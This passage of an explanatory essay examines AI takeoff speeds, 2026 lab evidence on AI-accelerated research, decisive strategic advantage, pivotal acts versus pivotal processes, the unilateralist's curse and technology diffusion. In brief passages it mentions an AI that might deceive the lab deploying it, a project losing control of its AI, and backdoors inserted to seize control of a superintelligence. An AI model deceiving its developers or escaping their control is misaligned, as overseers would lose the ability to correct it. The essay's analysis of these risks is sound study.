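A second objection is that ideas get harder to find. A defender can reply that the model already includes this effect as β, so any estimate of r accounts for it. But this reply works only while r stays at its measured value. As software approaches its limits, fewer improvements remain, and past data can't show how soon that will matter. *AI 2027* accepts that diminishing returns would eventually outweigh the speedup. It calculates that if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would run into them after 18 to 37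 days. On this view, the burst is brief, and its size depends on how much room for improvement was left at the start.

The third objection comes from Luuk (2026), who argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a superintelligence would still have to test its ideas, and that intelligence cannot shorten a test that depends on physical processes. A cell culture, for example, grows at the same speed no matter who designed the experiment.

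Luuk simulated an agent searching for improvements among many dead ends. A more intelligent agent picks a promising idea more often but needs just as long to test it. Its speed advantage therefore can't exceed the ratio between the two agents' skill at choosing. An agent that deliberately picks the best idea 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. In the simulations, its advantage ranged from 1.8 times, where there were few dead ends, to 8.9 times. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were fast and digital.

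The ceiling of nine depends on the skill levels that Luuk chose. When the weaker agent chose almost at random, the advantage rose to 82 times. Luuk also fixed the length of each test, although a better researcher might design shorter or more informative ones. The comparison between physical and digital work is more robust, and Luuk accepts that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error. AI software is mostly such a field, so slow physical tests are a weak objection to a burst in software, but a stronger one to the idea that new medicines, robots or weapons would follow within weeks. *AI 2027* allows for some delay, since factories need to buy and install equipment even under superintelligent management, but it acknowledges that its conversion of car plants into robot plants would be faster than any in history.

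Luuk's simulations also suggest a way to slow such a system deliberately. In the digital setting, adding ten steps that required outside authorization cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A very capable agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so mandatory waiting takes up a larger share of its schedule.

### Evidence from 2026

Sarma and colleagues say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published conflicting evidence about this between September and December 2026.

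OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

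Success rates varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but at only 35 percent of those to launch one and 25 percent of those to write the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. This unevenness limits the loop, as in the nine-tenths example, because people must still do the tasks that agents do badly.

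Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46 percent figure is close to that threshold, but it covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

The same study allows a rough comparison of the effort going into the loop with the resulting progress. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents' daily work per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. Yet frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI,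 compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

That is an acceleration of about 17 percent, though the two figures cover different periods. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of a researcher's work, total effort would have more than quadrupled, and the model would predict a much larger acceleration unless λ were very small. Much of the agents' work may be of low value, or compute may already be limiting research. Some of the gains may also appear only in later models.

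Judgments by OpenAI's staff are consistent with AI doing only part of the work of improving AI. According to iXBT, they credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's 2026 models, though some researchers had worked out ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher still felt better than the agents at spotting worthwhile ideas but had no confidence that this would last. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the agents for three months.

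In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of capabilities had climbed at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

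On November 29, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is a broader idea than one system repeatedly rewriting itself. The two accounts may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal while only keeping the index on its previous trend, which would be useful to Google but would not be an intelligence explosion.

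In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *AI 2027* had assumed that algorithms and compute each contribute about half of progress. A larger share for algorithms means that a software loop would act on more of what drives AI progress. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the labs may still need large numbers of chips to find those algorithms.

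Forecasters who have followed this evidence disagree about what it implies. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026). The update's forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is in tension with DeepMind's October finding.

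The researcher Ege Erdil gave a much lower figure in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but that date also depends on adoption, so it is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's forecasts for AI research. Erdil's 20 percent is more comparable with the group's 35 to 65 percent, though it allows an extra year.

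## Could a small group decide the outcome for everyone, and should it try?

A burst of AI progress could advance every laboratory at about the same time, or it could put one laboratory or government far ahead of the rest. Forecasts of how fast AI research will go are not enough to tell which would happen. People who expect a runaway leader think it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, an idea Nick Bostrom discussed at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the advantage is relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

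### How a small lead could become dominance

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), describe a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters think the first actor to build superintelligence will gain such an advantage. Their argument needs four premises:

1. One project is ahead when AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. The faster pace widens its lead.
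3. Rivals cannot copy its advances before it uses them.
4. It can turn better AI into power over people who resist.

The project must also keep control of its own AI. Otherwise the AI holds the advantage, and the people who built it are in the same position as everyone else.

A faster pace of research widens a lead. Suppose laboratory A automates its research six months before laboratory B, and automation makes progress ten times as fast. In the six months before B's speedup starts, A makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

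| A's lead when it automates | Research 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 1.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

*Progress, measured at the old pace, that A makes before B automates its own research.*

A's lead in calendar time has not grown. If B then also works ten times as fast, A would still be ahead because it would have newer inventions, but B would match each one only six months after A made it.

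Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the gap between the leader and the follower to keep growing. In the growth model behind the intelligence explosion, that happens only if r, the return on software research, is above 1. If r is below 1, the leader slows down first and the gap narrows.

B's pace during the first six months matters as much as A's. If leaked methods or weaker AI of its own already let B work three times as fast as before, B needs only two months to reach the threshold, and A gets 20 months ahead instead of 60. If B works ten times as fast, A's lead stays at six months of old-pace progress. Kokotajlo used a similar comparison in 2019, arguing that a lead of 3 years could be decisive if AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, and a lead of 0.3 years if it advanced 100 times as fast. Either lead equals 30 years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo accepted that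 the argument fails if leaks also become ten times as fast.

The effect is still small in 2026. OpenAI's figures imply an acceleration of about 17 percent, which would turn a six-month lead into a seven-month one.

The last premise, that capability converts into power, gets the least argument. Amadori and colleagues list what supporters have in mind: new weapons of mass destruction, defenses that would undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and swarms of autonomous drones. A leader with such weapons could shut down every other AI program by threat or by force. But most of these weapons require factories and physical tests, and the leader may have only months. A rival that saw this coming might also attack first.

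The closest historical test is discouraging for the doctrine. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it neither stopped the Soviet bomb program nor dictated terms to Moscow. The doctrine's defenders can answer that the American lead was in one kind of weapon, held in small numbers, while a superintelligence might provide a lead in everything at once.

### Do the gains stay in one place?

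The lead arithmetic assumes that advances stay inside the project that makes them, and Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on whether that is true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or longer, and each technology would contribute to others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad.

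In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argued that past growth is a poor guide to future growth because the process that makes improvements has seldom been able to improve itself. Natural selection produces better animals, but better animals rarely make natural selection work better. Yudkowsky counted sex and science among the few exceptions. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove the separation between the process and what it improves. Hanson had extrapolated from earlier economic revolutions to a future in which the economy doubles every month, but Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI with molecular factories would not be limited even to that pace. He wrote that it also would not have to cooperate with a large society of equals.

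Hanson replied that this theory's predictions about the past looked wrong. If changes to the process of innovation matter most, writing and science should coincide with the largest accelerations in history. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each seem to have sped up growth by a similar factor, and writing can hardly have caused farming when so few farmers could write. He also doubted that an AI able to redesign itself would have the wisdom to do it well.

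Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. Farming mattered to his account because it fed a hundred times as many brains and left a surplus to support specialists, but better weapons can be a real innovation without increasing the population. This is a fair point about measurement, but it removes most of the historical evidence that could have supported his theory. Hanson asked why anyone should then expect the next such change to cause an acceleration.

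Hanson bases his own case on how innovation usually works. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most of the value in tools comes from specific tools, and that most progress consists of many small improvements with an occasional larger one. The best available locomotive has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. If intelligence is like this, no single project can invent everything it needs. It has to buy or copy from others, and its competitors can do the same. Hanson did not rule out a sudden burst inside one project, but he thought people overestimated its probability.

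Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has a region specialized for vision but none for designing cars, yet people design cars anyway. In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, he said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each domain, and that GPT-3 had generalized even more, with a simpler design, than Yudkowsky himself had predicted. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favored Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But he also saw it as evidence against another of Yudkowsky's views, because GPT-3 could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent with goals.

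### The gaps between labs in 2026

Yudkowsky was right that a few general methods would achieve a lot. The same models now write software, prove theorems and diagnose patients. In 2019, Hanson also predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, and progress since then has made that forecast very hard to defend.

But general methods can spread too, and so far they have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and the gap between them is small. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. An Epoch AI analysis listed in Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* put the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier at seven months since 2023. As Hanson would have predicted, nobody has kept a breakthrough to themselves for years.

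This record doesn't rule out a decisive lead. A seven-month lag is harmless while AI speeds up research only a little, but if research ran ten times as fast, the same lag would amount to almost six years of progress at the old pace. For this reason, Alexander (2025) argues in *My takeaways from AI 2027* that open models would fall too far behind during a rapid transition to act as a check on the leaders.

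The public record also omits unreleased models, and the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. Outsiders can learn a good deal from a public model, for example by training their own systems on its answers, which they can't do with a model they can't query. A lab that kept its best system for its own research would therefore close one of the main channels of copying just when its research was speeding up. Competitors could still hire its staff, read its papers or steal its files. The most useful evidence on this question would be whether the gap between labs' internal models grows as AI takes over more of the research, but outsiders cannot see that gap.

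### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks a small group that pulled far ahead with an AI it could control would have to perform a "pivotal act", a single action that permanently removes a danger to everyone. LessWrong deliberately defines the term narrowly and illustrates it with a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Someone keeps dealing until an ace appears. Raising the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 percent would only be very desirable. Using an AI to copy 50 researchers into software and run them 10,000 times as fast would also count, because they could do about 27 years of unhurried safety research in a day.

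The narrow definition is meant to stop researchers from calling any useful project pivotal just because it might help indirectly. For example, a paper on unemployment among truck drivers could slightly improve relations between countries and so slightly reduce the risk of an arms race, but the danger from AI would remain almost the same.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that such an act is necessary. He says that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and estimates that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back, they only gain time, because weaker and weaker actors will eventually be able to build the same thing. A cautious lab that builds only weak, harmless systems does nothing to stop a reckless one. He concludes that while few actors have AI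 this powerful, one of them must use it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous version. In the conversation with Ngo, he estimated that this period would last between three months and two years in the best case.

Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that could decide the outcome is burning every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He says he does not advocate it, but uses it to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be. He expects every act that would work to be politically unacceptable. He also thinks no mild version exists, because people could already do any task easy enough for a harmless AI without one, and any AI strong enough for a harder task could also kill everyone if its goals were wrong. When Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than building tiny machines, since the AI would have to write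 AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

It is also unclear what would happen after the chips were destroyed. In the discussion below Andrew Critch's 2022 critique of the idea, one participant pointed out that every government would regard the team responsible as an enemy and would rebuild the factories. The team would need an AI capable of defeating the world's armies, and then it would have to govern or control the governments. Another participant agreed that destroying the chips wouldn't be enough unless something also prevented new ones from being made, and suggested mass persuasion as a less violent method. Any of these would give the team power over the rest of the world that nobody had granted it.

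### Critch's pivotal process

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Critch accepts much of the argument. He agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that one project will probably build an unsafe system eventually if the world lets them all continue. But he denies that the first lab to build advanced AI has to be the one that stops the others. He argues that well before then, the lab will have capabilities it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible, and that those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

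He expects most of the harm to come from the plan itself, long before anyone carries it out. A lab that intends to shut down its rivals by force must recruit people who tolerate such a plan, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders. As the staff grows, they will also suspect one another. Employees who leave will take word of the plan with them, and rival labs will race harder because they fear an attack on their property or even on themselves. If the lab succeeds, it will feel pressure to use its AI before competitors can defend themselves, and the AI might be deceiving the lab.

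Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AI companies planning to do this on their own authority.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the work among many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters can shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one lab built it alone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, approved and installed parts of it. He thinks the gradual version is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because it alarms fewer people.

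Yudkowsky replied that the proposal only sounds gentler because it is vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what they would do to a country that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any effective measure would be. His objection seems right about the immune system as Critch sketched it, which would require worldwide surveillance no matter who ran it. But it does not address Critch's point about the race that a hostile plan would set off.

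Other critics doubted that governments would act in time. One pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a virus or bacterium more infectious or more harmful, even though everyone understands why plagues are frightening and no large industry backs the research. The US government did stop funding some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, so demonstrations of danger can move governments, but one country's funding pause is far short of what Yudkowsky thinks AI requires. The same critic thought one group was many times more likely to carry out a successful pivotal act than the major governments were to do so jointly. Critch answered that this comparison ignored the fear and racing that the group's preparations would cause.

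Participants' answers depend a good deal on two prior beliefs. People who think disaster is nearly certain without a drastic intervention are more willing to accept drastic risks. People who expect AI to advance smoothly see more room for many small corrections and trust an ongoing process more than a single act.

### A national AI project

A government project falls between a lab acting alone and a process shared by many countries. The best-known argument for treating AI as a matter of national security came in 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027. About a year later he expected vastly superhuman AI, which he thought would speed up all of science and technology and so give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted far stricter security because American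 safety work would, in his view, be mostly irrelevant if another actor stole the finished model. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

The strongest arguments for such a project are security and coordination. A government can protect secrets better than a company can, and if it merged the domestic competitors, they would no longer have to race one another. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on such a merger, which lets the American project pause without falling behind. An elected government also has more right than a company's executives to make decisions of this size.

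Other countries, however, would see the same project as a bid for dominance. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI because rival states would sabotage it before they let it succeed. Amadori and colleagues describe a milder plan, held by some supporters of an American lead, in which a coalition of democracies would stay ahead and then use its position to press other countries into an agreement against the spread of dangerous AI. These supporters also regard China as a serious contender, so the plan is meant to improve their odds in a race they admit they could lose.

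Winning might also endanger the winner's own institutions. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence takes over the state. An engineer or a foreign hacker might insert a hidden way of controlling the system. A leader who controlled the system openly would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers, on which democratic checks depend. A project that remained accountable to American voters would still answer to only about 4 percent of the people it affected.

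### Why good intentions are not enough

Even if everyone discussed so far sincerely wanted what is best for humanity, the problem would remain. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a number of agents who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, and each estimates its value with some error. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one agent mistakenly judges it beneficial, and this becomes more likely as the number of agents grows.

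If each of N agents independently has a probability p of wrongly judging the action good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten groups that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, each group would have to be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explains that a winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a group that is alone in wanting to act should consider that its judgment may well be wrong.

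The same mathematics also works in reverse. Where every agent must agree, a single agent who underestimates a good action can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, the chance that at least one of them does so is again 65 percent. The rule for deciding therefore makes an enormous difference:

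| Rule for ten groups, each wrong 10 percent of the time | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 65% | Almost 100% |
| One group, chosen beforehand, decides for all | 10% | 90% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | About 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |

A vote does best because independent errors cancel out. Groups that read the same reports and share assumptions will often make the same mistake, so ten of them may be little better than one. AI labs hire from one another and use similar methods, so their errors are probably far from independent.

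"The Unilateralist's Curse" also covers what each agent in a group should do if the group cannot vote. The agent should judge how good the action is likely to be, given that no one else wants to act. In one of the paper's models, an action's true value and the error in each estimate both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. As the paper notes, people can rarely measure an action's value this precisely. A simpler approach is to accept the group's decision while still disagreeing with it, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought."

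History has examples of the unilateralist's curse. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported about two dozen, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although four governments that knew how had each decided to keep it secret. More recently, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui started pregnancies with human embryos he had edited, which others in the field had refrained from doing.

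The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a harder case. He realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war came, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which helped start the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether his initial decision to keep quiet was wrong.

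The unilateralist's curse supports both sides of the argument about pivotal acts. A lab that plans to disable its rivals is the kind of lone actor that should distrust its own confidence. But any one of several labs could also build a dangerous AI while the others refrain. If ten labs each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging their superintelligence safe, at least one would probably release it. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that voluntary restraint will fail.

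### When waiting is the greater danger

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal, which is that much progress has come from people who defied almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate that included the public might have voted for the leak.

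*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that society already discourages independent action enough, through loyalty, punishment, lost funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who insisted that doctors wash their hands. These cases are strong evidence against a general habit of deference but weaker evidence about AI. The mathematics of the curse assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Tubman and her opponents did not have, and if Semmelweis had been wrong, his colleagues could have gone back to their old practice.

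Another of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, whose decision had possible consequences on the scale that concerns AI researchers. In 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when its computers reported incoming American missiles. He judged the alarm false and told his superiors so, without proof. He had no time to gather opinions, and passing on the warning as real could have led to nuclear war.

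Caution can also lead to deaths without any emergency of that kind. In the discussion of Critch's proposal, one participant recalled that the US Food and Drug Administration blocked many COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more damage. The participant distinguished making a project less likely to cause a disaster from making the world less likely to suffer one. A careful lab that spends two years seeking international approval may avoid causing a disaster itself but be overtaken by a careless one.

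Suppose a group believes that its own drastic act has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that rivals have a 10 percent chance of causing one in each year of negotiations. Waiting two years for an agreement would then carry a 19 percent risk, so acting at once looks safer. But both figures are the group's own estimates, and among several groups, the one most likely to act is the one that has most overestimated the danger of waiting or most underestimated the danger of its plan. The unilateralist's curse therefore also applies to the decision not to wait.

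Deciding in advance who may act in an emergency would avoid some of this conflict. A designated body could move quickly, as Petrov did, without leaving the decision to whichever group was most alarmed. Bostrom and colleagues favor deferring to laws and institutions for a similar reason, but they point out that this works less well where no international rule exists, which matters a great deal for AI. Each country then follows its own rules, and the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

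## How quickly does society absorb a powerful technology?

Most of a new technology's effect on the economy depends on people outside the laboratory that invented it, who have to buy it, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. Economists call this process diffusion. Even a laboratory with a long lead in AI research would depend on diffusion, unless its AI didn't need other people at all.

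Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, and that it will change society slowly, over decades, as earlier technologies with uses in nearly every industry did. The term allows for large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

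They would expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, according to a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. So neither a disappointing new model nor a laboratory breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. The relevant evidence is how people use AI and how much more they get done with it.

### Four stages from discovery to effect

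Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into stages that proceed at different speeds. Diffusion covers the last two stages. The first three AI examples below come from Narayanan's conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | The generator and the electric motor | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
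| Innovation: products built on the methods | Power stations, and motors that a factory can buy | A code editor with AI built in | Products must work reliably in real conditions, where testing is slow and mistakes are costly |
| Adoption by individuals and firms | A factory owner replaces a steam engine with a motor | People use AI to make simple apps | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
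| Reorganization of work | Owners build new factories around the production line | Firms change who does a task and who checks it | Managers, workers, regulators and lawmakers have to change things together |

At the innovation stage, the difficulty is getting a system that can do something to do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because, for safety, they could expand each round of testing only slightly.

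Laboratory tests can also miss a tool's faults. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and a prediction based on that is no help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

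Adoption statistics can mislead because they count people who have tried a product once. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Reorganization is the least predictable stage, because no single user can bring it about. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide uses this case as an example of a barrier that a better product would not remove.

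### How factories absorbed electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still accounted for less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving machinery in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

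In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners built factories several stories high to keep the machines close to the engine, and arranged machines by how much power they needed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. They also had to hire and train workers differently, because the new layout gave workers more autonomy. Managers in many industries worked out these changes by experiment.

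Total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster from 1919 to 1929 than in the previous decade. David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

Slowness to learn was only part of the 40-year delay. Electricity became much cheaper in the 1910s, and an owner with a working steam-powered factory had good reason to use it until it wore out. Most offices don't need a new building to use AI, so the delay from replacing old facilities may be shorter. The part most likely to recur is the time it takes to learn by experiment how to reorganize the work.

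### What AI has changed for programmers

Programming ought to be one of the easiest kinds of work for AI to transform, because programmers already work on computers, they can test what AI produces, and many enjoy trying new tools. Two large studies from 2026 show how much of the gain from AI reaches the finished product.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, using records of when they used AI. Their matched event study compared the change in developers' output after they started using a tool with the change among similar developers who had not started. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved code changes by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

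But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180 percent gain in coding activity led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more software releases. IT Brew reports the same pattern for the agents that work alongside programmers, with 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more proposed code changes and 20 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

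Demirer and colleagues explain this by "weak links", steps that still depend on people and hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If AI and human effort matter equally at the start, a standard formula for output is:

output = (½ · H^(−3) + ½ · A^(−3))^(−1/3)

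H is human effort and A is AI's contribution, both set to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are a simplification, but the example shows how a huge gain in one part of a job can produce a modest gain in the whole.

An estimate like this reflects how people organized work during the study. The limit rises if AI takes over some of the human steps, and the second study shows this beginning to happen at one company.

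In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

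AI did not cause all of that increase. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

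Developers produced about 1.5 times as much after three months with AI and twice as much after nine. This increase looks like the learning that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but the AI models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

Developers gained 44 percent in codebases created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Similarly, electricity helped factories most in buildings designed for it.

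Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterward, though this measure can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Within months, AI had begun to replace some human review, which a model with a fixed elasticity would not predict.

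He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favorable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. Monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

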